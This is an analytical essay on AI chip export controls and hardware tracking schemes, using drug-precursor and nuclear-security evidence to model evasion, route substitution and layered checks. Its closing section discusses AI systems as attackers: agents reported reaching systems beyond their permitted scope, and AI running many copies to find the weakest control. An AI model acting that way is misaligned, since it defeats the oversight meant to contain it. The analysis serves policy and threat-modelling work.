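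The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this version did not force companies to install tracking technology, accepted some of their existing security practices, and let the Commerce Secretary waive some rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

By November, the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed it and two related bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed in early December to include it in the final defence package.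 Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The draft under discussion in November allowed site inspections, companies' own statements or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). How well the rule would detect smuggling depends largely on what the department accepts, since a company's own statement is of little use if that company is doing the smuggling.

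### Nvidia's own scheme

Nvidia has begun to track some chips itself. Its free Fleet Intelligence software reports on the condition of processors in data centres. Nvidia first required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join the scheme if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

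The software covered more than 100,000 processors at the time, about as many as a single leading AI developer may use. Customers install it themselves, and Nvidia says the software can read information on their computers but cannot change anything. It cryptographically confirms a chip's identity and condition on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia has not disclosed what will happen to customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. For now, the scheme is best at confirming that cooperative customers with recent chips are honest. That could still be valuable if inspectors then concentrated on everyone else.

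### Objections from chipmakers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's November announcement weakens the claim of infeasibility, but nobody has shown that a tool designed for willing customers would work against determined smugglers.

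Nvidia has objected most forcefully to built-in "kill switches" and secret means of access, which it says would give hackers a way into every chip. In August 2025, it said there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill forbids such features. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. Even so, the clause answers the objection to the bill itself, because a chip can prove its identity and reply to a server without giving anyone the power to turn it off.

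Nvidia has also questioned the need for tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company described the diversion found by authorities and journalists as insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. But the number of cases found is a poor measure of smuggling when nobody can routinely check where the chips are. Better checks would help show how much smuggling there is.

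Some of the burden would fall on honest customers. An American reseller with an office in Malaysia told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance under the Commerce Department's new rules, though he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. CAIS Action Fund argues that verification would allow the government to approve more exports, since it would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. The group assumes that the government will relax its restrictions once it has the evidence, but the bill's supporters are asking for tighter restrictions in the same defence package.

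The bill would help the authorities find out that a chip had gone missing but would not let them disable it. Foster told reporters he planned to propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online. That would deal with chips that stop reporting, but it would also make Nvidia's objection to kill switches much stronger.

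## How open routes grow after others are closed

Most of the examples so far have kept the price of each open route fixed, so attackers who lose one route move to the next cheapest and stay there. British card criminals began with a switch of this kind. People were already shopping by phone and internet when chip and PIN arrived, so criminals could move to fraud through those channels. But a route can become cheaper and easier to use as more attackers move to it. Rising prices attract new suppliers, and competition among them can bring prices back down. Attackers also get better at using the route and pass on what they know. The early gain from closing a route can therefore fade even if nobody defeats a control.

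Suppose the regime in the worked example covers both new and old chips, so that C* has risen from 10 to 25, the price of bribing an intermediary. If that price never changes, the regime adds 15 to the cost of each lot of computing power for as long as it lasts. Suppose instead that the trade through intermediaries doubles every year and each doubling cuts the price by a fifth.

| Year | Price of an intermediary | Cost the regime still adds |
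|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 8.2 | −1.8 |

An attacker who buys one lot a year pays 34 extra over the first five years, less than half of the 75 that a fixed price would have added. In the sixth year, using an intermediary costs less than new chips did before the regime began. Closing a route cannot help attackers while prices stay fixed, but it can if it causes a better route to grow. The example is harsh on the regime, because an intermediary's price cannot stay below what the computing power costs to provide, and the trade might have grown without the regime.

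### Height and duration

In the simplest terms, the gain from closing a route is the cost it adds multiplied by how long that cost lasts. If the added cost starts at h and falls steadily to nothing over T years, the total is

G = hT / 2

A control that adds 20 and fades within a year yields 10 in total, while one that adds 5 and takes eight years to fade yields 20. The second would still look much weaker in an evaluation done after a few months.

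Reuter and Caulkins (2003) raised this point about drug policy in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, a commentary on a study by Cunningham and Liu. The study estimated how far hospital admissions fell after new controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine. Reuter and Caulkins wrote that this estimate measures the height of the initial spike, whereas the benefit depends more on the area under the curve. They added that the burden on honest businesses and patients may hardly fade.

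A rule can therefore be worth having at first but later cost more than it achieves. If it prevents harm worth a total of 10 in its early years and none afterwards, and compliance costs 2 a year, its total cost exceeds its benefit after five years. Repeal makes sense only if the new route has become at least as cheap for attackers as the old one would be without the rule. Otherwise they would return to the old route, which means the rule is still preventing some harm.

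### Successive controls on methamphetamine ingredients

The American controls that Cunningham and Liu studied apply to precursors, the chemicals that become part of the finished drug. The government tightened these controls in steps because each rule left some form of the chemicals uncovered. A 1989 law made wholesalers keep sales records but left some medicines containing the same chemicals exempt. A 1995 rule ended part of that exemption, and rules in 1996 and 1997 extended the controls to products that combined the chemicals with other ingredients.

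Cunningham and Liu compared the path of methamphetamine-related hospital admissions before and after each rule in California, Arizona and Nevada. In the table, their results and the official price figures come from Reuter and Caulkins. The purity figures, for the mainland United States, and the recovery times come from a review of 26 studies by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*

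| Rule | Hospital admissions | Purity | Official price series | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | −35% (California only) | −17 points | +14%, over nine months | Purity began to recover after three years |
| 1995 | −48% to −71% | −68 points | No rise | Admissions began to recover after six months |
| 1996 | No effect | No effect | Not given | None needed |
| 1997 | −38% to −61% | −29 points | About +10%, for one quarter | Admissions began to recover after a year |

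The 1996 rule probably failed because large producers made little use of the products it covered. In the worked example, the equivalent would be making a route harder to use when few attackers were taking it.

Reuter and Caulkins doubt that the 1989 rule deserves all the credit for the drop that year. Emergency-room cases involving heroin and marijuana also fell by about a third, while the American and Colombian governments were attacking the cocaine trade. They also found that national survey estimates of new methamphetamine users did not fall after any of the rules.

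The best-documented disruption of the methamphetamine precursor supply came in May 1995, when the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors used in illegal production. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Related hospital admissions halved, and use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests came close to their old levels within eighteen months.

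If admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over eighteen months, the disruption prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a real benefit for a single enforcement operation, but far less than someone would expect if they assumed the 50 per cent drop lasted.

The official price series shows no increase in 1995, while Dobkin and Nicosia found a large one, which reflects how hard it is to measure the price of an illegal product. The cause of the fall that year is also uncertain. The shutdown came only three months before the new rule took effect in August, so the two studies may be attributing much the same fall to different measures. If the shutdown caused most of it, the episode is better evidence for finding the largest suppliers than for extending a rule to more products. Giommoni and colleagues note that none of the studies they reviewed examined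 in depth how strictly the rules were enforced.

### How the Mexican route grew

American producers did not recover as the market did. *Methamphetamine suppression and route of administration* (Cunningham, Liu and Muramoto, 2008) suggests that the regulations did lasting damage to domestic production but affected Mexican production only temporarily. With the domestic route weakened, Mexican producers took over the market.

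Studies of state laws passed between 2004 and 2006, which restricted retail sales of medicines that small laboratories used, show the same pattern more precisely. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that the laws cut the number of laboratories operating in a state by 36 per cent, but finds no change in consumption or price. In a 2023 study reviewed by Giommoni and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr estimate that the laws raised domestic production costs by 114 to 190 per cent. Imports then rose from about 60 per cent of the market to 75 to 85 per cent in the areas nearest the Mexican border, and from 40 per cent to 60 to 75 per cent in the areas farthest away. This substitution prevented 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase that the laws would otherwise have caused.

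Freylejer and Orr find that prices rose by 30 to 55 per cent, while the other study finds no increase. Both find that the added cost to buyers was much smaller than the added cost to domestic producers, as the worked example would predict.

Even the fall in small laboratories did not last everywhere. Laboratory incidents fell sharply but had risen again by 2013, according to *Domestic Meth Labs*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO found that electronic sales tracking helped shops enforce purchase limits but did not reduce incidents. Requiring a prescription appeared to work better.

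Mexico then began to restrict precursors itself. American seizures of the drug's more potent form fell by 62 per cent after Mexico's first controls in 2005 and by a further 40.5 per cent after a second rule that November, then partly recovered in 2006. The effect on use was smaller: the November rule reduced treatment admissions in Mexico by 12 per cent for about a year, and the proportion of Americans using the drug did not change significantly. Use fell much further in 2007, when the authorities closed one company that diverted chemicals. Treatment admissions in Mexico fell by 56 per cent, and the proportion of Americans who had used the drug in the past month fell by 45 per cent and had only partly recovered by 2013. Extending coverage to the route that had grown most had a larger and longer-lasting effect than further rules for American pharmacies.

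Giommoni and colleagues assessed 37 measures and found that 14 were effective. Effects on methamphetamine typically lasted between four months and two years. Effects on heroin lasted two to five years, and one rule affecting cocaine was still working after at least seven years. The reviewers attribute the difference to methamphetamine producers being able to relocate easily and having several alternative ingredients, while heroin and cocaine producers have few.

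In the cocaine case, too, an open route grew and was then closed. A 1989 law restricted an important processing chemical, and the price of cocaine in the United States rose by 36 per cent, but supplies recovered within one or two years. American production and exports of a close substitute rose sharply in the early 2000s. When the government restricted the substitute too in 2006, the price doubled and the number of people who had used cocaine in the past year fell by about a third. A fall of that size lasting seven years would prevent the equivalent of more than two years' use, a much larger total effect than that of the sharper shock to methamphetamine in 1995.

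The evidence for the 2006 rule's effect comes from a small group of researchers, and the effect is remarkably large, so some caution is needed. Giommoni and colleagues want to see the effect confirmed elsewhere. Other countries also import cocaine from South America, so if the American rule disrupted production, their markets should show a similar drop.

The comparison suggests that a hardware regime's gains will last longer where suppliers are harder to move or replace. Advanced chip factories are few and take years to build, so a gain from covering them could last a long time. Dealers, shell companies and sellers of remote access can set up again in another country within months. A regime might therefore raise the cost of making uncontrolled chips for a decade but reduce diversion for only a year or two.

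### Can controls stop a country building centrifuges?

Gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, may be an open route that needs no foreign supplier. Governments have long restricted exports of centrifuge technology, but Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that these restrictions can no longer be relied on. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and he judges that nearly every state could build it without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. A secret programme would also be extremely hard to detect.

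Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret studies by the American and British governments. He concludes that fourteen countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News reports his finding that today's policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

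The route became easier mainly because countries' own engineering improved while the technology they needed stayed the same. Export controls did not cause that improvement, whereas in the drug case American rules sent customers to Mexican producers. Regulators also have fewer remedies here, because they can slow an illicit supplier's growth by keeping customers away, but no export rule can stop a country from training better engineers.

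Export controls also failed to prevent new suppliers from emerging. In *Beyond Nonproliferation*, Ellis (2001) describes secondary suppliers of weapons technology steadily growing in number and ability, with Russia, China and North Korea the most significant. He considers these suppliers largely unaffected by the traditional controls, though he accepts that the controls may slow a programme or make it more expensive. Buyers can also become suppliers, as when members of Pakistan's nuclear programme, which had used foreign centrifuge technology, later sold such technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

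The political scientist Lisa Koch takes a more favourable view of supply controls. In work published in 2019, she argues that they frustrate and delay nuclear programmes even when they do not block them. Delay could matter partly because, in her account, governments speed up, slow down or reverse their programmes as their resources and security change.

On that account, a longer programme gives a government more occasions to stop, so delay is much less useful against a leader who will never reconsider. If a government has a 5 per cent chance of giving up in any year, a ten-year delay gives a 40 per cent chance that the programme ends before it succeeds, since 1 − 0.95^10 is 0.40. With a 1 per cent chance each year, the figure is only about 10 per cent.

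Kemp and Koch largely apply different tests. Kemp asks whether controls can prevent a country from building centrifuges, and Koch asks whether they make the attempt slower and harder. A programme that succeeds without imports after an eight-year delay would support both views. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early Union Carbide study for the US Atomic Energy Commission that is consistent with both. The company found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

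The two views may still differ on how much longer it in fact takes to build centrifuges independently than to import them. Import controls can delay a country by no more than that difference. If a competent country can now build a simple centrifuge almost as fast as it could buy one, the controls delay only governments that misjudge their options, but if building still takes five or ten years longer, they delay nearly everyone. Kemp's count of fourteen countries that succeeded shows that the independent route is open, but not how long each would have taken with free access to foreign technology.

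Counting programmes that went ahead also leaves out governments that never started one. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this omission makes economic and political sanctions look less effective than they are. The countries most afraid of sanctions don't start programmes, so the recorded cases are disproportionately those that sanctions were least likely to influence. The argument is about punishment and applies less well to export controls, which a government might expect to evade.

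The two sides are closer on policy than the title of Kemp's article implies. Kemp wants institutions that focus on why countries seek weapons, and LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* describes his proposal as a rebalancing away from excessive dependence on supply controls. Diplomacy aimed at a government's motives takes time, and according to Koch, supply controls can provide some of that time.

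### When partial coverage makes matters worse

A regime may do some good before its gains fade. Critics of partial coverage sometimes make the more serious charge that it pushes activity out of sight and burdens only the people who comply.

The drug studies contain some examples. After Canada tightened its precursor rules in July 2003 and January 2004, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions there rose by 20 and 21 per cent respectively, with no similar change for cocaine, opioids or alcohol. The drug's purity in the United States rose at about the same time, which Giommoni and colleagues attribute to Mexican producers filling the gap. They also report that thefts, burglaries and serious assaults rose by about 3 per cent after the American state laws of 2004 to 2006.

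Small producers had supplied most of the Czech methamphetamine market. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found that tightening the precursor rules in 2009 did not reduce arrests or poisonings. Organised crime and foreign groups became more involved, probably because they could import precursors from neighbouring countries with weaker rules. The police may then have faced fewer but more capable opponents.

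These results show that the danger is real, but not that it is common. A rise after a new rule may have other causes, and many of the ineffective measures in the review had no measurable effect in either direction.

Gomes first applies this objection to restrictions on access to AI models. If governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, he expects people to use informal channels or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Activity that auditors can partly see would move to places where they can see very little. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

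The survey shows that some employees use the tools despite bans. It does not measure how much employees would have used them without a ban, so it cannot establish that prohibition made the problem worse.

Gomes favours hardware controls but warns that they could have the same effect. Overly detailed rules would sometimes block lawful work and be expensive to follow, which could drive users to hardware without controls, while overly loose rules would achieve nothing. He also cites a warning that a remote off-switch could discourage even allied countries from using chips that contain one.

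Gomes replies that most people will stay inside a regime if it gives them an acceptable way to do what they want. Governments could pair restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, and could relax export rules for manufacturers whose chips have certified controls. Sites with no internet connection could renew their licences offline. He accepts that people who specifically want to avoid oversight would still leave.

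Keeping honest users inside matters for a reason beyond fairness, because they may be the customers who make an uncovered supplier viable. Suppose such a supplier has fixed costs of 1,000 a year and spends another 10 on each lot of computing power. There are 10 attackers and 990 honest users, and each wants one lot a year. With n customers, the supplier has to charge

10 + 1,000/n

If ten attackers were the supplier's only customers, each would have to pay 110. They would bribe intermediaries for 25 instead, and the supplier would never open. With 67 customers, the price drops just below 25 and the supplier becomes the attackers' cheapest route. Only 57 honest users, fewer than 6 in every 100, need to join the attackers to reach that number. If 240 honest users switch to the supplier, the price falls to 14.

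At first, honest users would not leave over a minor inconvenience. Lawful computing power costs 10 plus the burden of compliance, so the first 57 would leave only if that burden reached about 15. Once 240 had left, a burden of just over 4 would keep them away. A moderately burdensome regime could therefore keep its users for years and then lose them quickly if a government paid the supplier's early costs, as China has done for its domestic chip industry.

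The arithmetic supports Gomes's emphasis on alternatives, but it also shows that retaining "most" users may not be enough. In this example, losing just 10 per cent of them would give attackers a cheaper route. Gomes does not estimate what share would stay. His proposals to start with a few simple rules and to restrict a non-compliant chip's abilities without shutting it down should help, since both reduce the burden on honest users. They would do little about an attacker who can pay the fixed costs without sharing them.

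Research on nuclear policy gives his approach some support. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) compares policies for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and finds that some of the most prominent coercive ones are the most likely to backfire, while offers of lasting cooperation have the best prospects. There are exceptions among both penalties and incentives, so the choice of a specific policy matters more than a general preference for either kind.

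## How much harm a single evasion can do

The earlier examples were mostly about how many attackers a regime excludes. The value of excluding them depends on how harm grows with the number who still get through. The harm from card fraud grows with volume, so twice as many thefts cost about twice as much. Other harm requires a minimum scale, so an attacker achieves nothing until they have enough chips or material. And some harm is complete after one success. If someone publishes the parameters of a dangerous AI model, anyone can copy them, and a second leak of the same model adds very little.

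Suppose attackers make n attempts a year and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. They can expect np successes, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows what happens when a regime cuts the number of attempts from 100 to 30.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
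| 20% | 100 | 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 99.9% | 74% |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 99% | 56% |
| 5% | 30 | 1.5 | 79% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.02% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 0.15 | 14% | under 0.001% |

The regime always prevents 70 per cent of the expected successes, and therefore 70 per cent of any harm that grows with volume. When a single success is enough to cause the whole harm, the regime's effect depends on each attempt's chance of success. If that chance is 20 per cent, the regime is nearly worthless, because at least one of the remaining 30 attempts will almost certainly succeed. At 5 per cent, the regime reduces the chance of disaster only from 99 to 79 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, it reduces the chance from 39 to 14 per cent, a drop of almost two-thirds, because two successes in one year are so unlikely that preventing one usually prevents the disaster.

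These proportions can mislead. If the disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm, the regime prevents about 254 units a year on average when p is 0.5 per cent. It prevents nearly as much, 209 units, when p is 5 per cent, even though disaster remains likely. At 20 per cent it prevents about one unit. The weakest-link view is strongest when one success is enough to cause the disaster and even a few attempts will produce one.

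A low yearly risk also builds up. If attackers make 30 attempts a year for ten years, and each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 78 per cent.

A high rate of coverage can be inadequate for the same reason. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) recalls that Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, warned in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, that as many as 250 Soviet nuclear weapons could go missing even if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of them. According to Allison, an American-funded programme later helped to return all the tactical weapons to Russia. Near-complete coverage was possible there partly because a few governments held all the weapons, whereas AI chips have many owners.

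Even nuclear terrorism does not quite fit the single-success case. Each bomb could destroy a different city, so a regime that prevented seven bombs out of ten would save a great many lives. The single-success case applies only when the first success does all the damage, as with a leaked model or the destruction of humanity.

### Harm that needs a minimum scale

If an attacker needs five successes, the same regime looks far better. With p at 5 per cent, the chance of five or more successes falls from 56 to 1.6 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts the minimum for a nuclear weapon at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Potter notes in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of a book by the security analyst Michael Levi, that some outside experts think this figure is much too high. On the agency's figure, a group that could steal only 5 kilograms at a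 time would need five thefts. Similarly, a secret training project that needed 10,000 chips and could smuggle 2,000 at a time would need five shipments.

The calculation assumes that all the stolen goods reach the same group. The protection is stronger if they are split among several rival groups. But the amount a group needs to cause harm can fall, as it has been doing for AI computing. If a single shipment is enough, the protection disappears, and the chance of harm from 30 attempts is 79 per cent instead of 1.6 per cent.

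Scale also affects how much risk attackers will accept. Levi cites official American estimates that cocaine leaving South America for the United States in 2004 had a 35 to 70 per cent chance of getting there. Someone who sends 100 loads can absorb the losses. A nuclear trafficker may have only one small supply, and Potter thinks it is less obvious that they would accept similar odds. A border check that misses half of what passes through could therefore deter an attacker who can't risk a single failure, while barely affecting one who ships in bulk.

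### Checks at successive stages

A harmful plan usually has several stages, and a regime can put a check at each. Tegmark and Omohundro give an example from the Center for AI Safety, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and then release it from drones. Proof-gated systems could block this plan at six points. The design program would not produce a dangerous virus, data-centre chips would not run uncertified programs, and chip factories would not sell chips without safety checks. DNA synthesisers and drones would require their own proofs of safety, and automated accounts could not spread the group's message without proof that they were human.

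To carry out the attack, an attacker must pass four of these checks in turn, on design, computing, synthesis and dispersal. The factory check supports the computing check, and the check on automated accounts would come too late to save anyone from the virus. If an attacker has an even chance of passing each of the four, and the chances are independent, the probability of passing them all is 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent, even though each check alone would stop only half of attempts.

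That is still not enough against repeated attempts. With s1, s2 and so on up to sk as the chances of passing k stages, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s1 × s2 × ... × sk)^n

If four independent checks each stop half of all attempts, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts gets past all four is 86 per cent. If each check stops 90 per cent, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Moderate improvements at every stage can therefore prevent more evasion than a perfect control at one stage, if attackers can avoid that stage.

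Successive checks also make an uncovered route less damaging. Suppose an attacker runs an unrestricted design program on old chips and so avoids the checks on design and computing. The attacker still faces the checks on synthesis and dispersal, and has a 25 per cent chance of passing both. The gap makes the attacker four times as likely to succeed, but three attempts in four still fail. The strict weakest-link conclusion holds only if the attacker can get round every stage. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, and then AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Starting with the laboratories makes sense on this reasoning, because someone with a hidden computer still has to get the virus made.

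The 6 per cent figure assumes that a failure at any check ends the attempt. If a machine refuses a forbidden order without reporting it, the attacker can try again. With five tries at each check, the chance of passing one rises from 50 to 97 per cent, and the chance of passing all four rises from 6 to 88 per cent. A check that reports refusals, or locks after a few of them, is therefore much more effective than one that only refuses.

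### Levi's case for imperfect defences

After failing to kill the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA declared: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." Levi argues that the reverse is true of nuclear terrorism, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, an account of a talk he gave. Terrorists would have to obtain a weapon or the material for one, move it across borders and detonate it, and defenders need to stop them at only one of these stages.

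Both statements are correct, because an attacker has to be lucky at every stage of a plot and the defender has to be lucky in every plot. Levi's argument is therefore most persuasive when plots are few and have many difficult stages, while the IRA's applies to attackers who can keep trying.

Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) argues for combining defences such as secure storage, policing and intelligence. Besides multiplying the terrorists' odds of success at each stage, he proposes a "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", under which whatever can go wrong for them might well go wrong. Skill at one stage does not guarantee skill at the next, and he compares published bomb designs to car manuals, which do not enable the reader to build a car in a garage. He also cites research suggesting that many terrorist groups, including al-Qaeda, are cautious about tactics, and that their members may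 be willing to die but not in an operation that is likely to fail.

Uncertainty itself deters such groups. Levi considers having the authorities buy up nuclear material to price terrorists out of the market, but this could attract more thieves and suppliers. He prefers undercover operations aimed at buyers, which make a group less confident of success without adding to demand.

Potter finds the general argument sensible but thinks Levi presents it piecemeal. Levi wants governments to prepare for realistic plots and not only for the worst case, but he does not say precisely which plots are realistic. Potter also warns against ignoring the worst case altogether. In a hardware regime, the worst case is an attacker who is competent at every stage and so makes few of the mistakes that Murphy's Law predicts.

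The stages may also differ greatly in importance. The Tobin Project's *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11* supports layered defence but holds that the first layer is the crucial one, because the problem of finding nuclear material grows "a thousand-fold" once thieves have carried it out of the building. Stolen AI models may be an even clearer example, because a thief can copy a model in many places and later checks would have to deal with every copy.

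### When checks fail together

Multiplying the chances of passing each stage is valid only if the stages are independent. Bunn (2020) gives the main reason to doubt that they are in *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it*, a lecture at MIT: "In security, failures are not independent". An intelligent attacker, unlike an earthquake, will try to find the least protected site and to disable the main system and its backup together.

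Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an attacker has a way to defeat all four checks, and that otherwise each check works half the time, as before. The attacker's chance of success is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0625, or about 16 per cent instead of 6. Adding more checks of the same kind cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

A hardware regime could have several such common weaknesses. All the machines might rely on the same proof checker or signing keys. They might also share a mistaken specification. If it defines a dangerous virus too narrowly, the design program, the data centre and the synthesiser could all correctly prove that the same lethal virus counts as safe. Separate teams, specifications and keys would reduce the danger but would also mean more work for everyone.

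Insiders are another common weakness. Bunn says insiders took part in the known thefts of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and in most acts of sabotage. In 2014, an insider drained the lubricant from a turbine at the Doel-4 nuclear plant in Belgium, causing about $200 million in damage. Investigators could not identify the culprit, but they found that a contractor with access to a vital area of the plant had later left to fight for terrorists in Syria. He had passed a security review in 2009.

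Some checks exist only in name. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros. A regulator who counted that code as a separate layer of protection would have greatly overestimated how well the missiles were protected.

Attackers can also respond to a check by changing their plan. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) criticise models that give each stage a fixed probability, because terrorists learn and adapt. They cite research on airport metal detectors, which reduced hijackings but led terrorists to take more hostages and attempt more assassinations. In the end, these attacks killed as many civilians. The criticism applies less to Levi, whom they set apart because he examines the defences as a whole.

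The inputs to such models are also largely guesswork. Bunn gives a pessimistic and an optimistic set of assumptions about nuclear terrorism. The pessimistic set has two capable groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of trying to acquire material in any year, while the optimistic set has one group with a 10 per cent chance. The sets differ similarly on the later stages, and the resulting probability of an attack within ten years is 27 per cent for the pessimistic set and 0.78 per cent for the optimistic one. Bunn considers even the lower figure far too high a risk of a city being destroyed.

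Published estimates differ much more. Downes and Hobbs report a range from one in three billion a year, by the political scientist John Mueller, to more than one in two, by Allison. But Allison says his estimate was for a decade, which works out to about 7 per cent a year. The two estimates still differ by a factor of about 200 million.

Allison bet colleagues that an attack would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. He argued that one decade without an attack is weak evidence against an estimate of 51 per cent, since that estimate leaves a 49 per cent chance of no attack. He then made the same forecast for the decade to 2024, which also passed without an attack. On his estimate, the chance of two such decades was about 24 per cent, so the record is some evidence against it but does not settle the matter. The hardware regime does not yet exist, so nobody has better data for it. Downes and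 Hobbs recommend using risk models to find out where experts disagree, and the stage arithmetic is more useful for that than for predicting how often attackers will succeed.

### When delay is worth having

Many controls would delay an attacker's project without stopping it. The value of the delay depends on how much defences improve in the meantime. Suppose a group would cause a disaster in two years without the regime and in five years with it. If better vaccines, safer software or other defences reduce the damage such a disaster would do by 30 per cent a year, the three-year delay cuts the harm to 34 per cent of what it would have been. If defences don't improve, the same disaster happens three years later.

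Even that delay has some value, because it gives people three more years without the disaster. For harm that recurs every year, such as fraud, it prevents three years of losses. But attackers may improve as well. If better AI raised the potential damage by 50 per cent a year while defences reduced it by 30 per cent, the damage would grow by a factor of 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 each year. A three-year delay would then make the disaster about 16 per cent worse.

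It also matters how long the danger lasts. Allison reports a calculation by the investor Warren Buffett that if the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack is 10 per cent a year, an attack within 50 years is 99.5 per cent likely. If governments reduce the yearly chance to 1 per cent, the 50-year risk falls to 39.5 per cent. Over ten years, the same reduction would cut the total risk from 65 to 10 per cent, which is a larger drop in proportion, though not in percentage points. Over 500 years it would make hardly any difference, since even a 1 per cent yearly risk would almost certainly lead to an attack.

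Governments used some of the time after the Cold War to make lasting improvements. Allison's list includes removing all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries and closing more than 50 civilian research reactors or converting them to safer fuel. Meanwhile, other dangers grew, including North Korea's nuclear stockpile, and US-Russian cooperation on nuclear security collapsed after 2014.

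The most valuable use of the delay a hardware regime creates may be to change the kind of harm that a single evasion can do. Bunn describes nuclear security as a system with hundreds of sites, where a failure at any of them could be catastrophic. Besides strengthening each site, he suggests having fewer sites, limiting the consequences of a failure and improving the ability to recover. Similarly, if a vaccine is ready before an engineered virus appears, someone could still make the virus, but one success may no longer be enough to cause a catastrophe.

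### When the attacker is an AI system

Levi's argument depends heavily on human limitations, such as terrorists' mistakes, lack of expertise and fear of failure. Tegmark and Omohundro expect every sufficiently advanced AI system to match the best human experts at hacking and breaking codes, so skill would no longer be scarce. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had reached systems outside their permitted scope.

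Cheap searching would help an AI system find the weakest route. In the earlier example, finding the one supplier of uncontrolled chips cost 21 on average, too much for a buyer who needed a single lot. If an AI system could check each supplier for 0.02 instead of 2, the search would cost about 0.2, and even the smallest buyer would find the cheap chips.

An AI system could also make many attempts at once by running copies of itself. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, going from 30 attempts to 3,000 raises the chance of at least one success from about 14 per cent to almost 100 per cent. To keep it at 14 per cent, the defenders would have to make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed.

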